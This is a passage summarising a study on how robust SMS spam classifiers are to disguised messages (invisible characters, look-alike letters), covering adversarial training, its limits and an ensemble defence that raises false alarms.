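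Small classifiers therefore still need to be robust. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to achieve this for text messages. The researchers examined three phone apps, three online services and 11 freely available models. Each missed more than 5 percent of spam even before the researchers altered it. The best app missed 8 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate messages. The researchers also sent test messages with invisible characters and look-alike letters between real phones, and both kinds of disguise arrived intact.

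When the researchers trained their own models on altered messages, the models became more resistant to similar alterations, such as other single-letter changes, but a large performance gap remained for look-alike characters. The benefit may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers made the altered training messages from part of the test set. Using a table to replace look-alikes with ordinary letters could close some of the gap without any training.

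Salman and colleagues got better results by combining several models with different designs and tokenizers, and treating a message as spam if any of them flagged it. A disguised message then gets through only if every model misses it. The rule also produced more false alarms, which would be a serious drawback for a filter that blocks messages directly. False alarms do less harm in a first stage that passes flagged posts to a language model, because the language model can still clear them, but checking each one adds to the cost.
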